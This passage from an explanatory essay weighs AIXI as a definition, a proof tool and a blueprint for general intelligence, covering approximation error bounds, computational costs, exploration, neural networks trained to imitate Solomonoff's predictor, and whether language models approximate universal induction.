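Some predictors are this bad in rare environments. One example is a predictor that matches the exact mixture except along a single sequence. After an opening stretch to which the mixture gives a one in a million chance, its next 1,000 predictions along that sequence are all 50/50. Sequences drawn from the mixture almost never start this way, so the change adds at most 0.001 bits on average. But in the environment that produces exactly this sequence, those 1,000 predictions give a total squared error of 500.

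No computable predictor can stay this close to Solomonoff's mixture over an endless sequence, because the bound would then limit its error even on the output of a program that always prints the bit the predictor considers less likely. Over sequences of a fixed length, a computable predictor can stay this close, and the same bound applies. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, and say they checked and revised them.

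The choice of universal machine matters here too. Suppose we train a predictor on one machine's prior and test it on another's. If translating between the machines takes $c$ bits, the bound on the average extra error includes a term of about $4^c\eta$. When $c = 10$, this term is about a million times $\eta$.

A designer can protect a neglected family of environments by giving it a fixed share of the training data, because the penalty then depends on that share and not on how rare the family was before. But the designer has to think of the family in advance. A general intelligence should also cope with tasks that nobody thought of, and the guarantee is weakest for those that are rare in training.

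### What richer environments cost

According to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computing resources to achieve linear improvements in intelligence. They consider such algorithms "more theoretically than practically interesting".

For AIXI*tl*, each extra bit of program length doubles the computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold per year over the last decade. At that rate, the maximum program length could grow by two bits per year, or 20 bits in ten years, which is between two and three characters of program text.

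MC-AIXI-CTW avoids this explosion in computing time, but it can need enormous amounts of data. Suppose the next bit is 1 whenever the last 20 bits contain an odd number of 1s. A few lines of code can express this rule, but a suffix tree needs a separate branch for each of about a million possible contexts. Data from one branch doesn't improve its predictions in any other.

Defenders argue that a universal problem solver should be expected to need this much computation, since some problems require exhaustive search. Even if they are right, the amount of computation needed is no smaller.

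A better reply is that a useful agent doesn't have to be fast in every environment. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in nearly all domains beyond toy problems, including chess. Progress comes from more efficient search, which uses better priors, heuristics and learned estimates of value. A chess program can play extremely well without searching every possible game, and an approximation of AIXI might find shortcuts that work in our world. The objection about the amount of computation required is therefore strong against brute force, but it doesn't rule out more efficient approximations. Genewein and colleagues call these an active area of research, but say that practical algorithms that scale remain "elusive".

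### Exploration rules added by hand

The random actions that made up for MC-AIXI-CTW's short planning horizon were its designers' choice and did not come from AIXI's formula.

The theory includes agents with explicit exploration rules, such as BayesExp and Inq. But a limited agent can't follow those rules exactly, because they require it to calculate how much it expects to learn from entire plans. The guarantees for BayesExp and Inq also assume that the agent's class of environments contains the true one.

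A teacher could guide AIXI's exploration. Hutter imagined AIXI controlling a humanoid robot and wrote that it would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery. AIXI would start with essentially no knowledge of our world and would have to learn vision, language and movement. Defenders of AIXI add that a teacher could correct its false beliefs by giving it the right experiences.

A limited agent calculates the value of information using its own mixture of models, so it can't predict any benefit from discovering a pattern that none of those models can express. Neither longer planning nor a teacher fully solves this problem. For example, an agent that used suffix trees for the source with growing gaps would treat the late 1s as random and have no reason to investigate their timing. The critics are right that AIXI's theory doesn't determine how much such an agent should explore.

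### Who deserves the credit

Hutter describes MC-AIXI-CTW as a combination of award-winning ideas from data compression and a search algorithm that had been very successful in computer Go. One critic concluded that if such a program ever got much further than earlier attempts at general intelligence, new ideas would deserve the credit, rather than its resemblance to AIXI. The critic agreed that every working method approximates AIXI in some sense, but compared this to calling a hot-air balloon an approach to landing on the Moon.

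Hutter favours starting from a general principle and then looking for effective approximations. His example is minimax, the rule of choosing the move with the best outcome against the strongest replies. In chess, minimax doesn't specify how to evaluate a position, but it makes clear what the evaluation is for. AIXI guided the design of MC-AIXI-CTW in a similar way, providing the plan of combining a mixture that favours simple models with a search through future actions.

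*Genetic algorithms with DNN-based trainable crossover as an example of partial specialization* (2018) treats practical learning methods in general as specialised forms of universal induction. Its examples include the Neural Turing Machine, a neural network with an external memory that can learn simple algorithms. The paper acknowledges that such work isn't explicitly presented as universal induction. The theory can describe these methods, but it may not have helped anyone find them.

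Genewein and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the theory, concede that it has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately show how to build a modern combustion engine.

### A definition, a tool for proofs and a blueprint

How much these objections matter depends on what AIXI is supposed to be. As a definition of intelligence, it doesn't have to run on a computer, and a poor approximation doesn't refute it. Hutter called it "more a theory or formal definition" than an algorithm, and a gold standard that practical programs should aim for. The standard's dependence on the choice of prior is a more serious problem. Genewein and colleagues also mention the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in ours.

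AIXI is also used to prove things about agents. Its defenders argue that even its failures are useful, because a precise model lets researchers find exactly which assumptions cause them. Orseau's theorem is an example, since its proof allowed researchers to design agents that avoid the failure. Critics reply that a theorem about an incomputable agent doesn't automatically apply to a program that approximates it. Researchers need further theorems to connect the two, and these may depend on the method of approximation. Li and Teng provide such a connection for prediction, but their results don't cover agents that act.

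The four premises count mainly against the third claim, that AIXI is a blueprint for building a general intelligence. They show that AIXI's formula and faster computers are not enough to build one, though they don't prove that every approximation must fail. A successful approximation would also need a way to learn rich models without searching through programs one by one, and large neural networks are the leading candidate.

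### Training networks on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein, Hutter, Orseau, Veness and colleagues tried to train neural networks to imitate Solomonoff's predictor. Their method relies on the fact that a network trained to predict sequences from many sources, without knowing which source produced each one, gets the lowest average loss by making the same predictions as a Bayesian mixture of those sources. If the sources are random programs, that mixture is Solomonoff's predictor.

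To make this computable, Grau-Moya and colleagues limited the programs. They used a language with seven instructions, ran each program for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept at most 256 symbols of output. Each network trained on 64 million sequences. They also trained networks on sequences from random suffix trees and on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

On the suffix-tree data, the largest networks matched context tree weighting, which is the best possible predictor for such data. They included a Transformer, the kind of network used in large language models, and an LSTM, an older kind that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. This is good evidence that a network can learn to predict like a Bayesian mixture, but the mixture in this case is the same limited kind that MC-AIXI-CTW uses.

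Nobody can calculate the optimal score for the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with a loose estimate based on program length. All the networks did better than the estimate, and larger networks generally did better than smaller ones. The networks trained on random programs also transferred some of what they learned to the other tasks, although the gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks was small.

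The Transformers did badly on test sequences from suffix trees or algorithmic tasks that were four times as long as those in training. LSTMs did best on the longer suffix-tree sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal in the way Solomonoff's predictor is. They prove that training converges to that predictor in the limit, but only if the network can represent the right predictions and the training method can find them. They call these assumptions unrealistic.

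### Language models as universal predictors

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that when large language models learn new tasks from a few examples, this could be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) goes further and offers a proof that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior, and that using the model to predict text approximates Solomonoff induction. Its experiments cover classifying texts from a few examples, which is a very small part of what a universal predictor should be able to do.

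*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposing view, as its title makes clear. Its subtitle adds that self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis".

Genewein and colleagues are more cautious. They say that one can view training on internet-scale data as a resource-limited approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. But they call the theoretical case for current methods neither complete nor conclusive, and note that today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

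Both sides could be partly right, because "approximate" can mean close on average or close in every environment. Li and Teng suggest their results help explain why language models do well on broad benchmarks but fail on rare tasks.

Human data may also help with the choice of prior. Random programs hardly ever produce anything like a book or a game of chess, while internet text contains many things people care about. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that a prior can favour some programs over others and remain universal, as long as it gives every program a positive probability. This is equivalent to choosing a different universal machine. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training on as much interesting data as possible may be the practical remedy for how arbitrary that choice is.

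### What prediction leaves out

The networks trained on random programs only had to predict, while AIXI also has to plan and explore. So the networks never had to choose between earning reward and learning something new.

Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI's recipe would be to add explicit planning and decision-making to the trained predictor. They leave open how far the software around today's language models does this, and how far the models learn it implicitly when developers fine-tune them with rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* stresses that developers usually treat the predictor only as a starting point for the agent's policy, and then train the agent to do more of what worked in the past. AIXI instead uses its predictions to work out what would happen if it acted differently.

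Planning with predictions learned from other people's behaviour can also go wrong. Suppose a drug raises the survival rate of severely ill patients from 30% to 50%, and doctors give it only to them. Patients with mild illness survive 95% of the time without it. If the records don't show how ill each patient was, a good predictor will assign a 50% chance of survival to patients who take the drug and 95% to those who don't. An agent that chose treatments using these predictions would never give the drug, because the predictions are accurate only while doctors decide who gets it. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that watching others is not always enough to learn to make decisions.

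They also note that a predictor could in principle perform most of AIXI's functions, and cite Self-AIXI and AIQI. But Kim and Lee's guarantees for these agents hold only if the agents keep taking random actions, so even with a very good predictor, the designers had to add exploration separately.

Approximation can make this problem worse. In the earlier slot machine example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 tries the uncertain arm B if it assigns B at least about a 1% chance of paying. Suppose the exact mixture assigns B a 2% chance, while a network trained to imitate it assigns only 0.5%. By Li and Teng's measure, this is an error of less than 0.02 bits. Yet an agent using the network would never pull B, while one using the exact mixture would pull it and find out whether it pays.
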